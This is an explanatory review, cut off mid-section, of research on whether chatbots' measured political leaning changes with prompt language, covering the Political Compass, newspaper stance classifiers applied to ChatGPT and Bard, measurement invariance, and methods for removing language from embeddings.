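# Does a chatbot's political leaning depend on the language it is asked in?

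## What is being measured, and what would make a leaning specific to English

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that generate text by predicting, piece by piece, how a passage continues. When researchers ask these models political questions, the answers are usually left of centre. Most of this evidence is in English. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (Weeber, Ceron and Padó, 2025) reviews a series of such tests, all but one of which used only English. But people use these chatbots in dozens of languages, and a result found in one language may not hold in another.

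In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models, "Which side is justified in the 'Aegean islands' dispute between Turkey and Greece?" GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, sided with Greece when asked in English or Greek, and with Türkiye when asked in Turkish. The researchers used three phrasings in each language and took the majority answer, so one stray reply cannot explain the reversal.

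The dispute is between two countries, and neither side is left or right. The change here was in stance, the position for or against something that a single answer expresses. A leaning is the tendency of many stances, taken together, towards one political side. A model's leaning shows language dependence if the measured leaning changes when only the prompt language (the language in which the user writes and the model normally replies) changes.

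### How one model comes to write in many languages

Developers build a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they run a huge amount of text through the model, much of it from the web, and gradually adjust its internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next word or word fragment. A multilingual model is trained this way on text in many languages and uses the same numbers for all of them, whether English, Greek or Turkish. The model also picks up political views from the text. Smirnov (2026) points out in *The Language You Ask In* that English dominates most training collections, and a disproportionate share of that English comes from Western, digitally connected populations.

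In the second stage, human raters compare alternative replies to the same request, and the developers train the model to produce more of what the raters liked. The model can learn the raters' politics this way, along with their taste in prose. Weeber and colleagues cite an earlier hypothesis that tuned models lean further left because the people hired to write and judge examples tend to be young, well educated and liberal.

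English dominates this stage too, possibly for commercial reasons. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, observe that regulators, public benchmarks and academic audits focus almost exclusively on English, which gives a company more reason to refine its political answers in English than in Spanish or French. They had no data on what companies spend, so this is only an argument about incentives.

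It is unclear whether a multilingual model works in English internally and translates at the end. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) compared several methods of detecting which language a model uses in its intermediate steps, and the methods gave conflicting results, some favouring English much more than others. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) found that internal representations of sentences with the same meaning formed a distinct cluster for each language, including French, Spanish and Portuguese. A model could therefore have the same political leaning across languages, but its construction does not guarantee this.

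A monolingual model is trained or finetuned on text in a single language. Finetuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Finetuning a model on a language does not automatically give it the political views of the people who speak that language. In *Friend or Foe?* (2026), a model finetuned for Ukrainian supported the Ukrainian position on contested questions less than the tested models did on average, whether the prompts were in English, Ukrainian or Russian.

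### The instruments

The Political Compass is a web questionnaire of 62 statements, each with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". It yields two coordinates between -10 and 10, an economic one running from left to right and a social one running from libertarian to authoritarian. In the scoring that Levy Yeyati and colleagues use, 18 statements count towards the economic axis, 43 towards the social axis and one towards neither. Every answer carries a fixed weight, and the coordinates follow from the sums of the weights:

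economic = (sum ÷ 8) + 0.38

social = (sum ÷ 19.5) + 2.41

The added constants decide where zero lies, so the "centre" is partly a convention of the test, and whether a model counts as "left" depends on that convention. Subtracting a model's English score from its French score cancels the constants, so they don't affect the gap between the two languages.

Voting advice applications, such as Germany's Wahl-O-Mat and Switzerland's Smartvote, ask voters about current policy and report which parties or candidates gave the most similar answers. The 2023 edition of Smartvote has 75 questions, including whether Switzerland should introduce a minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month, each with four possible answers from yes to no. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) put Smartvote to 66 models and compared their answers with those of 184 members of the Swiss parliament's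 lower house. On these applications, "left" means close to one country's left-wing parties, whereas on the Compass it means a negative number.

Graded writing tasks are closer to ordinary use. *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (2026) used 36,000 prompts in English and Chinese to ask models to write about 60 political issues drawn from American and Chinese news outlets. Each text was then labelled positive, neutral or negative according to its stance on the issue.

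To assign such labels to thousands of texts, researchers usually use a stance classifier, a model trained to label a text as, for instance, Left or Right. An early multilingual study applied newspaper classifiers to articles by ChatGPT and Google's Bard in English, German, Spanish and Catalan. The classifier's faults are separate from those of the chatbot that wrote the texts. Researchers sometimes use a classifier on a language that was absent from its finetuning data, which is called zero-shot language transfer. If the classifier is less accurate in that language, its errors can be mistaken for a change in the chatbot's leaning.

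The scoring method can give equivalent answers different scores in different languages. In *Bias Beyond Borders*, Nadeem, Seth and colleagues (2026) had models respond to Political Compass statements in short free text and ran a classifier over the responses. They multiplied the classifier's confidence in its chosen label by 10 for a strong answer and by 5 for a moderate one, with a plus or minus sign for direction. A "strongly agree" at 90 per cent confidence scores 9, and the same label at 60 per cent scores 6. If the classifier is less confident in Urdu than in English, the Urdu scores will be closer to zero even where the models gave equivalent answers.

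### Three explanations

When someone measures the same model's political leaning in two languages, there are three broad explanations for the scores, and more than one can be true at once.

According to the **shared leaning** account, the model has one political tendency and expresses it in every language. Scores should then agree across languages, apart from chance variation, even if the speakers of those languages differ in their political opinions.

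On the **separate leanings** account, a chatbot has a different tendency in each language. Smirnov suggests two possible causes. The training texts in each language may present the same matters differently, or the raters for each language may hold different views. Scores should then differ between languages, and the differences should follow opinion among the speakers. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) reports such a pattern for the war in Ukraine. The study ranked countries by three models' answers in their languages, and the ranking correlated moderately with public opinion of Russia (between 0.55 and 0.59). But *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) tested how models judge disputes between countries and found only marginal differences when it translated its English prompts into Russian, French and Chinese.

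On the third account, an **uneven instrument**, the chatbot's leaning is the same in every language, but the questionnaire or classifier measures it differently in each. Such an instrument lacks what psychometricians, who study the measurement of attitudes and abilities, call measurement invariance. An instrument has this property if it measures the same thing in the same way in every language or group. Without it, a difference between two scores may reflect a difference in the thing measured, in how it was measured, or in both.

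The word "yes" can mean different things in different languages. An English speaker who disagrees can answer "Do you not agree?" with either yes or no, while the Japanese *hai* ("yes") to a neutral question of this form confirms the disagreement. In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) collected 1.1 million replies from eight models in six languages to questions about short moral stories. They scored many of the replies twice, once by the opening yes or no and once by the whole sentence. The two scores conflicted in 3.3 per cent of replies on average after a plain question such as "Was what Finn did wrong?", and in 31.3 per cent after "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?" Counting only the opening words would therefore have recorded changes of judgment that the full sentences did not contain. The stories were moral, not political, and a scale of agreement avoids this problem.

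Their data also give the shared account some support. The researchers removed what all models had in common in each language, then checked which other set of answers each remaining profile most resembled. In 39 of 48 combinations of model and language, the closest match was the same model in another language, compared with about 5 expected by chance. When the models answered in free sentences instead of choosing from fixed options, the count fell to 15.

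Missing answers distort scores as well. A refusal is a response that declines to take or report a position, or that cannot be read as a position. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025), unreadable answers to the Political Compass were rarest in English, at 0.3 to 1.8 per cent, and much more common in Persian. Neutral answers can be just as uneven across languages. *Large Means Left* (2025) tested two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 model on the Wahl-O-Mat, and each gave more than 20 neutral answers in German and none in English. A Mistral model in the same study was neutral on all but three statements in English. Final scores alone can therefore make a model look more moderate in one language when it may only be choosing the middle option more often.

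These accounts can also be combined. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) instructed models to answer from various ideological positions in 14 languages. Changing the language often moved the coordinates by 0.5 to 0.8 points, but a model told to be left-libertarian still landed nearer the left-libertarian region than the opposite corner. The study interprets this as a political map shared across languages, with a shift in measurement between them. That is plausible for positions adopted on instruction, but it does not show what position the model takes without such an instruction.

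### Why the scores alone do not decide

Weeber and colleagues point out that equal scores across languages don't prove a shared leaning, because separate leanings may happen to coincide. They therefore retrained two models on English political material and checked whether the models' leanings in other languages shifted too.

A model can also get the same total score in two languages while answering individual statements differently. Levy Yeyati and colleagues ran the Political Compass on five models in English, Spanish and French, and Qwen-2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored -6.276 on the economic axis in both English and Spanish. When they recalculated the gap on thousands of random redraws of the statements, 95 per cent of the results lay between -0.688 and 0.688. If the average answers had matched on every statement, every redraw would have given a gap of exactly zero, so some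 answers did differ, and the differences cancelled out in the total. After the researchers reworded the statements by machine-translating them into German and back, the model scored 1.469 points further left in Spanish than in English.

Unequal scores are not reliable proof of separate leanings either. On the official questionnaires, GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, scored 2.125 points further right in Spanish than in English. With the reworded statements, that gap almost disappeared (-0.031), while the gap between French and English shrank from 4.781 points to 2.594. Wording probably explains much of the Spanish result, but it cannot by itself explain the French one.

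A political leaning is specific to English if the same model shows it in English but not in other languages. The difference must be larger than the variation in the model's answers when the same questions are repeated, and it must remain when the questions are retranslated, when they are reworded, and when a different test is used.

### Side, distance and order

Losing a leaning in another language can mean several things, which studies often don't distinguish. A model may cross the centre, or it may stay on its side and move closer to the centre or further away. Two models may also swap places, so that the one further left in English is further right in Spanish. *Language-Dependent Political Bias in AI* (Yuksel, Catalbas and Oc, 2025) reports Political Compass scores for GPT-3.5 and Google's Gemini 1.0, both long since replaced, that include all three kinds of change. Negative scores mean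 left on the economic axis and libertarian on the social one.

| Prompt language | ChatGPT, economic | ChatGPT, social | Gemini, economic | Gemini, social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | -4.13 | -5.49 | -5.88 | -5.28 |
| Spanish | -5.88 | -4.72 | -4.75 | -4.72 |
| French | -2.25 | -2.31 | -2.25 | -3.44 |
| Persian | 0.25 | 2.26 | -3.00 | -3.33 |

ChatGPT changes side only in Persian, and only just on the economic axis. In French it stays left of centre, but at little more than half its distance in English. Gemini is further left than ChatGPT in English but less far left in Spanish, though both are left of centre in both languages. Yuksel and colleagues took the most frequent of seven answers from Gemini but treated ChatGPT's answers as fixed, so there is no way to tell how much of ChatGPT's movement is due to chance.

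The side a model falls on is the steadiest of the three. Levy Yeyati and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-5.2, in English, Spanish and French. All five were economically left in every language, and they were socially libertarian in every case except GPT-3.5 in French.

The models' order held up much less well. Of the ten possible pairs among the five models, four or five reversed relative to English, depending on the language and the axis. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on five pairs on average. Some of the reversals mean little, because the three OpenAI models were within 0.07 points of one another on the English economic axis. Others are larger. On the economic axis, Mistral Large went from the least left-wing of the five in English to the most left-wing in Spanish, which accounts for all four Spanish reversals on that axis.

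The order of the models also helps to separate the explanations. If a translation pushed every model the same distance to the left, it would change how far each one sits from the centre, and perhaps which side it falls on, but the order would stay the same. A reversal in the order beyond chance means that the language affected some models differently from others, as it did between English and Spanish, when GPT-3.5 moved right on the economic axis and Mistral Large moved left.

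## Newspaper classifiers applied to ChatGPT and Bard in English, German, Spanish and Catalan

By August 2023, ChatGPT was declining to take positions on the Political Compass questionnaire, and a developer could train a model to sidestep the questionnaire's statements because they are public. *Multilingual Coarse Political Stance Classification of Media* (España-Bonet, 2023) therefore measured leaning indirectly. The study had ChatGPT and Google's Bard write newspaper articles in four languages, used classifiers to label each article Left or Right, and then rated each chatbot as if it were a newspaper with an editorial line.

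The study tested two systems that are now outdated, ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5 and Bard, which Google has since replaced with Gemini. It still matters because its classifiers often labeled the same texts differently, and it includes enough checks for a reader to work out why.

### How the classifiers learned Left and Right

Finetuning a stance classifier takes thousands of labelled articles, and the only hand-labelled newspaper collections were in English and German. España-Bonet used distant supervision, in which the labels come from an outside source instead of from someone who has read each text. Every article from an outlet that a rating site placed on the left counted as Left. The ratings came from AllSides, Media Bias/Fact Check and Political Watch, and from Wikipedia for outlets those sites didn't cover. The articles came from OSCAR, a filtered collection of web pages, and included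 742,691 from 47 American outlets, 301,825 from 38 Spanish ones, 143,200 from 12 German ones and 70,496 from 19 Catalan ones.

Many articles in a left-wing paper are not about politics. The study used a topic model, a program that groups texts by the words they tend to share, and kept only the articles in groups such as government, the economy, law and international affairs. This removed 31 per cent of the English articles, 39 per cent of the German and 49 per cent of the Spanish. The English filter seems to have worked. Volf and Simko (2025), in *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts*, later reused the English articles along with 11 other collections, and their best tool for recognising political text did well on all of them, including these articles, except for a different set of news articles.

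The classifier could also have learned to recognise newspapers instead of politics, because a standard footer identifies the outlet and the outlet determines the label. España-Bonet therefore removed headers, footers and other repeated text, and cleaned the test newspapers by hand. Parliamentary speeches pose the same problem, because a speaker's identity nearly always determines the party label. In *Multilingual Power and Ideology Identification in the Parliament*, Çöltekin, Kopp and colleagues (2024) used speeches from 29 parliaments. They replaced party names with a placeholder, took at most 20 speeches from each person, and kept the speakers in the test set out of the training set. A simple classifier based on short strings of letters still scored 71.7 for the Spanish parliament and 66.4 for the Catalan one, on a measure where guessing gives about 50. It scored only 45.0 for France. The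 left and right in Spanish and Catalan politics therefore differ in their wording even without the obvious clues, though such differences are harder to detect in some parliaments than in others.

España-Bonet then finetuned four classifiers from XLM-RoBERTa, a model pretrained on text in 100 languages. Three were finetuned on articles in a single language (English, German or Spanish), and the fourth on articles in all three. "Monolingual" here describes only the finetuning, because all four classifiers start from the same multilingual model. Each language had nearly equal numbers of Left and Right articles (31,445 and 30,745 in German, for instance), so an article's language did not help predict its label.

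None of the classifiers was trained on Catalan text, so Catalan was a test of zero-shot language transfer. Only five of the Catalan outlets on the study's list have a political label, and just one of those, *Diari de Tarragona*, is right-wing.

### The check on unseen newspapers

The four classifiers correctly labelled between 95.9 and 99.2 per cent of held-back articles from the outlets they were trained on. A classifier that merely recognised the outlets would have done just as well, so the informative test used newspapers absent from the training data, one left-wing and one right-wing per language: *Slate* and *The National Pulse* in English; *My Heimat* and the *Preußische Allgemeine Zeitung* in German; *Mundo Obrero* and *El Diestro* in Spanish; and *Vilaweb* and *Diari de Tarragona* in Catalan. España-Bonet counted a paper as correctly classified if more than half of its articles received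 the right label.

The table gives the percentage of articles labelled Left. A useful classifier should produce a large gap between the two papers.

| Newspapers in | Classifier finetuned on | Left-wing paper | Right-wing paper | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 82 | 11 | 71 |
| English | all three languages | 81 | 7 | 74 |
| German | German | 87 | 71 | 16 |
| German | all three languages | 65 | 65 | 0 |
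| German | English | 67 | 42 | 25 |
| Spanish | Spanish | 55 | 12 | 43 |
| Spanish | all three languages | 61 | 19 | 42 |
| Catalan | all three languages | 65 | 13 | 52 |
| Catalan | English | 95 | 84 | 11 |

English works well with either classifier. Spanish works less well, mainly because both classifiers labelled many articles from the left-wing *Mundo Obrero* as Right.

The German-only classifier failed on the right-wing test paper, labelling 71 per cent of its articles Left, although it had the highest accuracy of all the classifiers (99.2 per cent) on articles from familiar outlets. This pattern would be expected if the classifier had learned to recognise its newspapers. España-Bonet attributes the failure to a lack of variety in the German data. Setting aside the two test papers left ten outlets, four of them right-wing. Two papers, *Die Tageszeitung* and the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*,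 had supplied about four-fifths of the left-wing articles collected.

The right-wing German test paper was also an odd choice. The topic model put 328 of the paper's 375 articles into one group, which the study labels "Nazism" and whose typical words include those for history, church, museum and East Germany. Only about 5 per cent of the articles from the other four right-wing German papers fell into that group. The classifier may have failed on the test paper because of its subject matter, and might have done better on a more ordinary conservative daily.

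The multilingual classifier labelled 65 per cent of the articles in each of the two German papers as Left. España-Bonet concludes that it was responding to the language of the text and not to its stance. The result shows that the classifier could not tell the two papers apart and was likely to label any German text mildly Left. The reason is less clear, because the German training data were balanced and so did not link the language itself with the left.

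The English-only classifier put both German papers on the correct side, doing better than either classifier trained on German articles. España-Bonet attributes this to the greater variety of the American sources. In Catalan, however, the same classifier labelled 84 per cent of the right-wing paper's articles Left. The multilingual classifier got both Catalan papers right, perhaps because it was also trained on Spanish, which is closely related to Catalan. The study reports no result for the Spanish-only classifier on the Catalan papers, which would have tested that explanation directly.

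### What the classifiers found in the chatbots' articles

España-Bonet drew up a list of 101 subjects, among them abortion, housing prices, capitalism, Margaret Thatcher and Greta Thunberg, translated them by hand, and inserted each into the request "Write a newspaper article on". ChatGPT wrote one set of articles in February 2023 (English and Spanish), one in March (German) and one in May (all four languages). In August both chatbots wrote two sets in all four languages. The table shows the percentage of articles labelled Left. "Own" is the classifier finetuned only on the article's language, and "mixed" is the one finetuned on all three training languages.

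| Articles | English, own | English, mixed | German, own | German, mixed | Spanish, own | Spanish, mixed | Catalan, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, February | 75 | 93 | – | – | 65 | 53 | – |
| ChatGPT, March | – | – | 97 | 69 | – | – | – |
| ChatGPT, May | 26 | 40 | 96 | 65 | 25 | 26 | 71 |
| ChatGPT, August, first set | 54 | 85 | 99 | 100 | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| ChatGPT, August, second set | 52 | 85 | 100 | 100 | 51 | 36 | 47 |
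| Bard, August, first set | 57 | 75 | 82 | 82 | 74 | 35 | 66 |
| Bard, August, second set | 61 | 82 | 81 | 90 | 74 | 44 | 68 |

Most of these figures have a margin of error of 8 to 11 points, which España-Bonet estimated by redrawing the articles at random 1,000 times. The margins account for chance variation in which articles the chatbot wrote, but not for errors the classifier makes consistently.

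The two August sets agree closely for ChatGPT, so the results did not depend on a single batch of text, but they did depend heavily on the classifier. The English-only classifier labelled 54 per cent of ChatGPT's English articles from August as Left and the multilingual one labelled 85 per cent as Left, so the two must have given different labels to at least 31 of the 101 articles. Changing the classifier also moved Bard from one side to the other in Spanish, with the share of its articles labelled Left falling from 74 per cent to 35 per cent.

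Some of this disagreement arises because the classifiers had no neutral option, so they gave political labels even to texts with no political content. The study removed sport, culture and technology from the newspaper articles, but its list of 101 subjects included soap operas, the latest iPhone, Rafa Nadal and "Saturday's game". The English-only classifier labelled ChatGPT's August article on Saturday's game Right, while the multilingual one labelled it Left.

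Other conditions changed along with the language or the date. Bard's replies depended on the user's location, and the study prompted it from Berlin for English and German and from Barcelona for Spanish and Catalan. Differences between Bard's English and Spanish replies could therefore reflect location as well as language. The ChatGPT prompts also changed over the year, and the last version added instructions such as leaving out subheadings.

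España-Bonet tested whether length could explain the swing in May, when ChatGPT's English articles averaged 585 words, up from 337 in February. The English training data contained more Right than Left articles at both lengths, yet the classifier labelled most of the February articles Left, so length alone does not decide the label. The May articles also had a new layout, with blanks for an author's name, a date and a city, and the length check does not rule out an effect of that layout.

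Bard, unlike ChatGPT, still answered the Political Compass, and España-Bonet compared its scores with the labels on its articles.

| Prompt language | Economic axis | Social axis |
|---|---|---|
| English | -6.50 | -4.77 |
| German | -8.00 | -7.13 |
| Spanish | -5.75 | -4.15 |
| Catalan | -6.75 | -4.56 |

Bard scores as left-wing and libertarian on the Compass in all four languages, and is furthest from the centre in German. España-Bonet treats this as indirect support for the classifiers. The Spanish result agrees with the Spanish-only classifier, which also put Bard on the left, but contradicts the multilingual classifier, which put Bard's first set of Spanish articles on the right. España-Bonet also acknowledges that a chatbot might choose left-wing answers and write right-wing articles.

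*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), a review of earlier Compass tests, lists this study's test as a forced choice between four options, entered by hand into the chat window, with no robustness checks. Bard's 2.25-point economic gap between German and Spanish may therefore not reflect a real difference in its leaning. The Catalan scores also depend on the study's own translation from Spanish, because no official Catalan version existed.

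### Correcting for the classifiers' errors

The newspaper check can be used to roughly adjust the chatbot results. The calculation below was made for this reference and does not appear in the study.

Let x be the true share of Left articles in a set, s the share that the classifier labels Left in the left-wing test paper, and f the share that it labels Left in the right-wing one. If the classifier treats chatbot articles as it treats newspaper articles, the share p that it labels Left will be

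p = x·s + (1 − x)·f

Solving for x gives the corrected share:

x = (p − f) / (s − f)

For ChatGPT's first set of English articles from August, the English-only classifier has p = 0.54, s = 0.82 and f = 0.11. The corrected Left share is 0.43 ÷ 0.71, or about 0.61. If the published margins are treated as independent, the range is about 0.46 to 0.75, so even here the articles could be anywhere from roughly evenly split to three-quarters Left.

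For the multilingual classifier in German, s and f are both 0.65, so the denominator is zero and the corrected share is undefined. A classifier that labels both papers' articles in the same proportions cannot be used to place a third source between them. The German-only classifier is hardly better. Its 99 per cent for ChatGPT in August becomes a corrected share of 1.75, which is impossible because a share cannot exceed 1. The table gives the other results, using the first set for August.

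| Articles | English, own | English, mixed | Spanish, own | Spanish, mixed | Catalan, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, February | 0.90 | 1.16 | 1.23 | 0.81 | – |
| ChatGPT, May | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 1.12 |
| ChatGPT, August | 0.61 | 1.05 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Bard, August | 0.65 | 0.92 | 1.44 | 0.38 | 1.02 |

At least one of the correction formula's assumptions must be wrong. Sampling error can push a share slightly above 1, but it can't explain Bard's 1.44 in Spanish, where the lower end of the margin of error is about 1.17. The two classifiers also still disagree after the correction. The Left share of ChatGPT's English articles from August is 0.61 with one and 1.05 with the other, and the gap for Bard in Spanish is wider than before.

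The formula assumes that every article in a test newspaper shares the newspaper's stance, which España-Bonet did not expect to be true. If a left-wing newspaper contains some neutral or right-wing articles, the classifier is more accurate than s and f indicate, and the formula overcorrects, pushing the results towards 0 or 1 and sometimes beyond. Volf and Simko cite an earlier measurement in which only 3.11 per cent of individually labelled articles differed from their outlet's rating. This supports the assumption for American news, but it is weak evidence for *Mundo Obrero* or *Diari de Tarragona*.

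The formula also assumes that the classifier makes the same errors on chatbot text as on newspapers, which there is good reason to doubt. Volf and Simko tested nine existing classifiers on their 12 collections, scoring them from 0 to 100. One classifier, finetuned on political statements generated by GPT-4, scored 99 on that collection and 51 on España-Bonet's English newspaper articles, where guessing would give about 50. Another, finetuned on news articles, scored 75 on one set of statements generated by GPT-4 and 15 on a second set, where it also had to recognise the centre. The GPT-4 statements are much shorter than newspaper articles, so these figures don't apply directly here, but they show that accuracy on one kind of text is a poor guide to accuracy on another.

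A third difficulty is that the formula does not account for neutral articles. Suppose that a fifth of ChatGPT's English articles in August were neutral and that the classifier labelled half of those Left. The Left share would then be about 0.50 and the Right share 0.30, instead of 0.61 and 0.39. The training data had no neutral class, so such guesses cannot be checked from the study.

### Which conclusions hold up

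España-Bonet concludes that ChatGPT moved from left to neutral between February and August 2023, passing through a right-leaning period in English and Spanish. There is good evidence that the swing to the right in May reflects a change in the texts, since the share labelled Left fell by 27 to 53 points in both languages and with both classifiers. It is uncertain whether the politics of the articles changed or mainly their layout.

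The evidence for a move to neutrality in August is much weaker. In English, it depends on preferring the English-only classifier. In Spanish, it depends on treating 50 per cent of articles labelled Left as neutral, but the Spanish-only classifier labelled only 55 per cent of articles from the left-wing newspaper *Mundo Obrero* as Left, and 12 per cent from a right-wing newspaper. By that measure, ChatGPT's Spanish articles were close to those in *Mundo Obrero*.

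The study also reports that Bard leaned left in all four languages. The articles support this for English and Catalan, but the two classifiers disagree for Spanish, and neither is reliable for German. Bard's Compass scores are on the left in every language, but they come from a questionnaire rather than the articles.

The more important claim for language dependence is that ChatGPT's leaning differed between languages. The German-only classifier gave the most striking but least reliable evidence, labelling at least 96 per cent of ChatGPT's German articles Left at every date. España-Bonet therefore also ran the English-only classifier on the May articles in other languages, and it labelled 60 per cent Left in German and 87 per cent in Catalan, compared with 26 per cent in English. The Catalan figure means little, because this classifier also labelled 84 per cent of the right-wing Catalan newspaper's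 articles Left. The German figure is more informative, and correcting it for the classifier's error rates on German newspapers raises it to 72 per cent, compared with a corrected 21 per cent for English. This difference is slightly larger than its margin of error, and it depends on one unusual right-wing newspaper.

The comparison between Catalan and Spanish is stronger, although the study does not emphasise it. The multilingual classifier treated the Catalan and Spanish test papers very similarly, labelling the left-wing ones 65 and 61 per cent Left and the right-wing ones 13 and 19 per cent. Yet in May it labelled 71 per cent of ChatGPT's Catalan articles Left and only 26 per cent of its Spanish ones, a gap of 45 points that is far outside the margins of error. The Spanish-only classifier labelled 25 per cent of the Spanish articles Left, so the low Spanish figure is not peculiar to one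 classifier.

By August the gap had shrunk to 10 or 11 points, which is within them. The difference between ChatGPT's answers in the two languages was therefore not stable, even over three months. For Bard, prompted in both languages from Barcelona, the same classifier found gaps of 31 and 24 points in the same direction, but the Spanish-only classifier would reverse that conclusion.

All of these comparisons rely on one test newspaper per side in each language, and the margins of error don't account for this. A different left-wing Catalan paper might have produced a different s, which would change every corrected figure. The multilingual classifier sorted the Catalan papers correctly, which is encouraging for the claim that classifiers transfer to closely related languages, but there were only two papers.

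Walker and Timoneda (2024), in *Identifying the sources of ideological bias in GPT models through linguistic variation*, found a difference between Catalan and Spanish using human coders instead of a classifier. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to complete the sentence "The independence of Catalonia will be" 500 times in each language, and the coders marked whether each completion opposed independence. For GPT-3.5, 31 per cent of the Catalan completions and 61 per cent of the Spanish ones did. "Illegal" was the first word of 20 Spanish completions and no Catalan ones. GPT-4's completions opposed independence less often in both languages, but a difference between the languages remained.

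Walker and Timoneda found a smaller gap on abortion. GPT-3.5 gave a liberal completion to a sentence about a woman who has an abortion 43 per cent of the time in Polish and 53 per cent in Swedish. With GPT-4 the figures were 57 and 67 per cent. The English figure rose much more, from 49 per cent with GPT-3.5 to 96 per cent with GPT-4.

Because people coded the completions, the result can't come from a classifier that had learned to recognise newspapers or languages. But the study used only one sentence per topic in each language, so a small difference in how a sentence reads could affect all 500 completions. Support for independence is also more common on the left, but opposition exists on both sides, so a stance on it doesn't map simply onto left or right. The result is good evidence that GPT-3.5's stance on independence depended on the language, but only indirect evidence about its overall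 leaning.

### Taking the language out of the classifier

If a classifier confuses language with stance, one remedy is to stop it from detecting the language. *Contrastive Language Adaptation for Cross-Lingual Stance Detection* (Mohtarami, Glass and Nakov, 2019) was an early attempt at aligning languages. Its method brings together texts that express the same stance in different languages and pushes apart texts that express different stances. The method needs some labelled examples in the new language.

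Bharathi and Zubiaga (2024), in *Zero-shot Cross-lingual Stance Detection via Adversarial Language Adaptation*, tried to do without such examples. They finetuned a classifier on 4,493 English tweets about COVID-19 vaccines and tested it on tweets in French, German and Italian. They added machine translations of the English tweets to the training data, and then used adversarial training. One part of the system is trained to tell English from other languages using the numbers that represent each text, while the part that produces those numbers is trained to make that impossible.

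The average score across the three languages rose only slightly, from 0.487 to 0.520 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Applying adversarial training directly to the original classifier cut the average to 0.350 and the French score from 0.50 to 0.16. Even the best version labelled more than half of the negative and neutral tweets it got wrong as positive, the most common label in the English data. Removing traces of the language is not enough to make a classifier recognise stances in German.

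Another line of work edits a model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent whole texts, without changing the model itself. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (Fan, Sachan and colleagues, 2025) used summaries of Swiss court decisions, each available in German, French and Italian. The main direction of variation in the German and French embeddings separated the two languages almost perfectly. As a result, a search for the closest match to a German summary tended to find other German summaries instead of the French summary of the same decision.

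They removed the language with a method from *LEACE* (2023). If X is a text's embedding and C its language, the method finds the matrix P that changes the embeddings as little as possible while removing every linear relation to the language:

minimise E‖PX − X‖², subject to Cov(PX, C) = 0

With one embedding model, the share of summaries whose counterpart in the other language came first in the search rose after the change from 0.18 to 0.75 for German and French, and from 0.82 to 0.98 for French and Italian, which are more closely related. The difference between the two pairs fits España-Bonet's suggestion that Spanish helped the classifier with Catalan.

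Fan and colleagues tested whether texts about the same case or topic ended up close together, but not whether a classifier could tell Left from Right. Once the embeddings have zero covariance with language, the average embedding is the same in every language, so any linear classifier will give each language the same average score. A researcher who calculated P from a chatbot's own articles would therefore remove any real political difference between its German and English articles along with the effect of language. It would be safer to calculate P from newspaper articles, with Left and Right balanced in each language, and then apply it to the chatbot's texts.

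The method also does not remove everything. In *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?*, Kiepura, Ash and colleagues (2026) tested versions that do not need language labels. On the Swiss summaries, one version that grouped the embeddings automatically did as well as the version with labels. On news articles in English, German, Spanish and Chinese, the simpler automatic methods left much more language information in the embeddings. In some cases, a linear classifier could barely detect the language or source any more, but a nonlinear one still could. España-Bonet's classifiers were nonlinear, so they might still have used the language even after a method that only blocks linear classifiers.

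Better training data may help more than erasure, at least for German. Schneider, Steuber and colleagues (2026), in *Ideology Prediction of German Political Texts*, used no newspapers for training, so their classifiers could not learn to recognise outlets. They used speeches from the German parliament and party positions from the Wahl-O-Mat. For the speeches, they inferred which parties agreed with the speaker from the applause and heckling in the official record. The classifier estimates how much each party would agree with a text. Each party has an arrow pointing left, right or somewhere between, and the sum of the arrows, weighted by agreement, places the text on a scale from -1 to 1, with the centre at 0.

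They tested 13 models on articles from 33 German newspapers, which 1,148 survey participants had placed from left to right. The best model was off by 0.172 on average, or about 9 per cent of the scale. German newspapers are therefore not unusually hard to classify, and the failure in 2023 probably had more to do with the ten training outlets and the choice of test newspaper. But the scale is based on German parties, so a score of -0.3 has no direct equivalent in English or Spanish.

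A researcher can also ask a large language model to place each text on a political scale, without training a classifier. *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging* (Le Mens and Gallego, 2023) applies this method to tweets, British party manifestos and European Union policy speeches in 10 languages, averaging the model's answers over many sentences. The results were generally more accurate than those of classifiers trained on large amounts of labelled data. When a chatbot wrote the texts, though, the model rating them is the same kind of system. If the point it treats as the centre shifts with the language, it could hide a real difference in the articles or create a false one, so it would need the same check on known newspapers in each language.

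## Writing tasks graded in many languages

Writing studies have become much larger since España-Bonet had two chatbots write about 101 subjects. Researchers collected just over 148,000 texts from six models before Sweden's 2026 parliamentary election, according to Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026). Researchers usually use a machine to grade that many texts and, like the newspaper classifiers, it may mistake a difference in language for a difference in political stance.

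### English and Chinese texts about two countries

*Bias in the East, Bias in the West* used a language model as the grader and tested it in both English and Chinese. Its prompts combined 100 templates based on realistic requests, such as "Write a letter to my boss about X", with 30 issues about China and 30 about the United States, each framed in three ways.

Two American models (GPT-4o-mini and Meta's Llama 3.3) and two Chinese ones (DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-3) responded. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then placed each text on a five-point scale from wholly favourable to wholly unfavourable, or marked it as a refusal. Between 43 and 67 per cent of the texts were neutral, depending on the model, the language and the country concerned. Subtracting the percentage of unfavourable texts from the percentage of favourable ones gives these balances:

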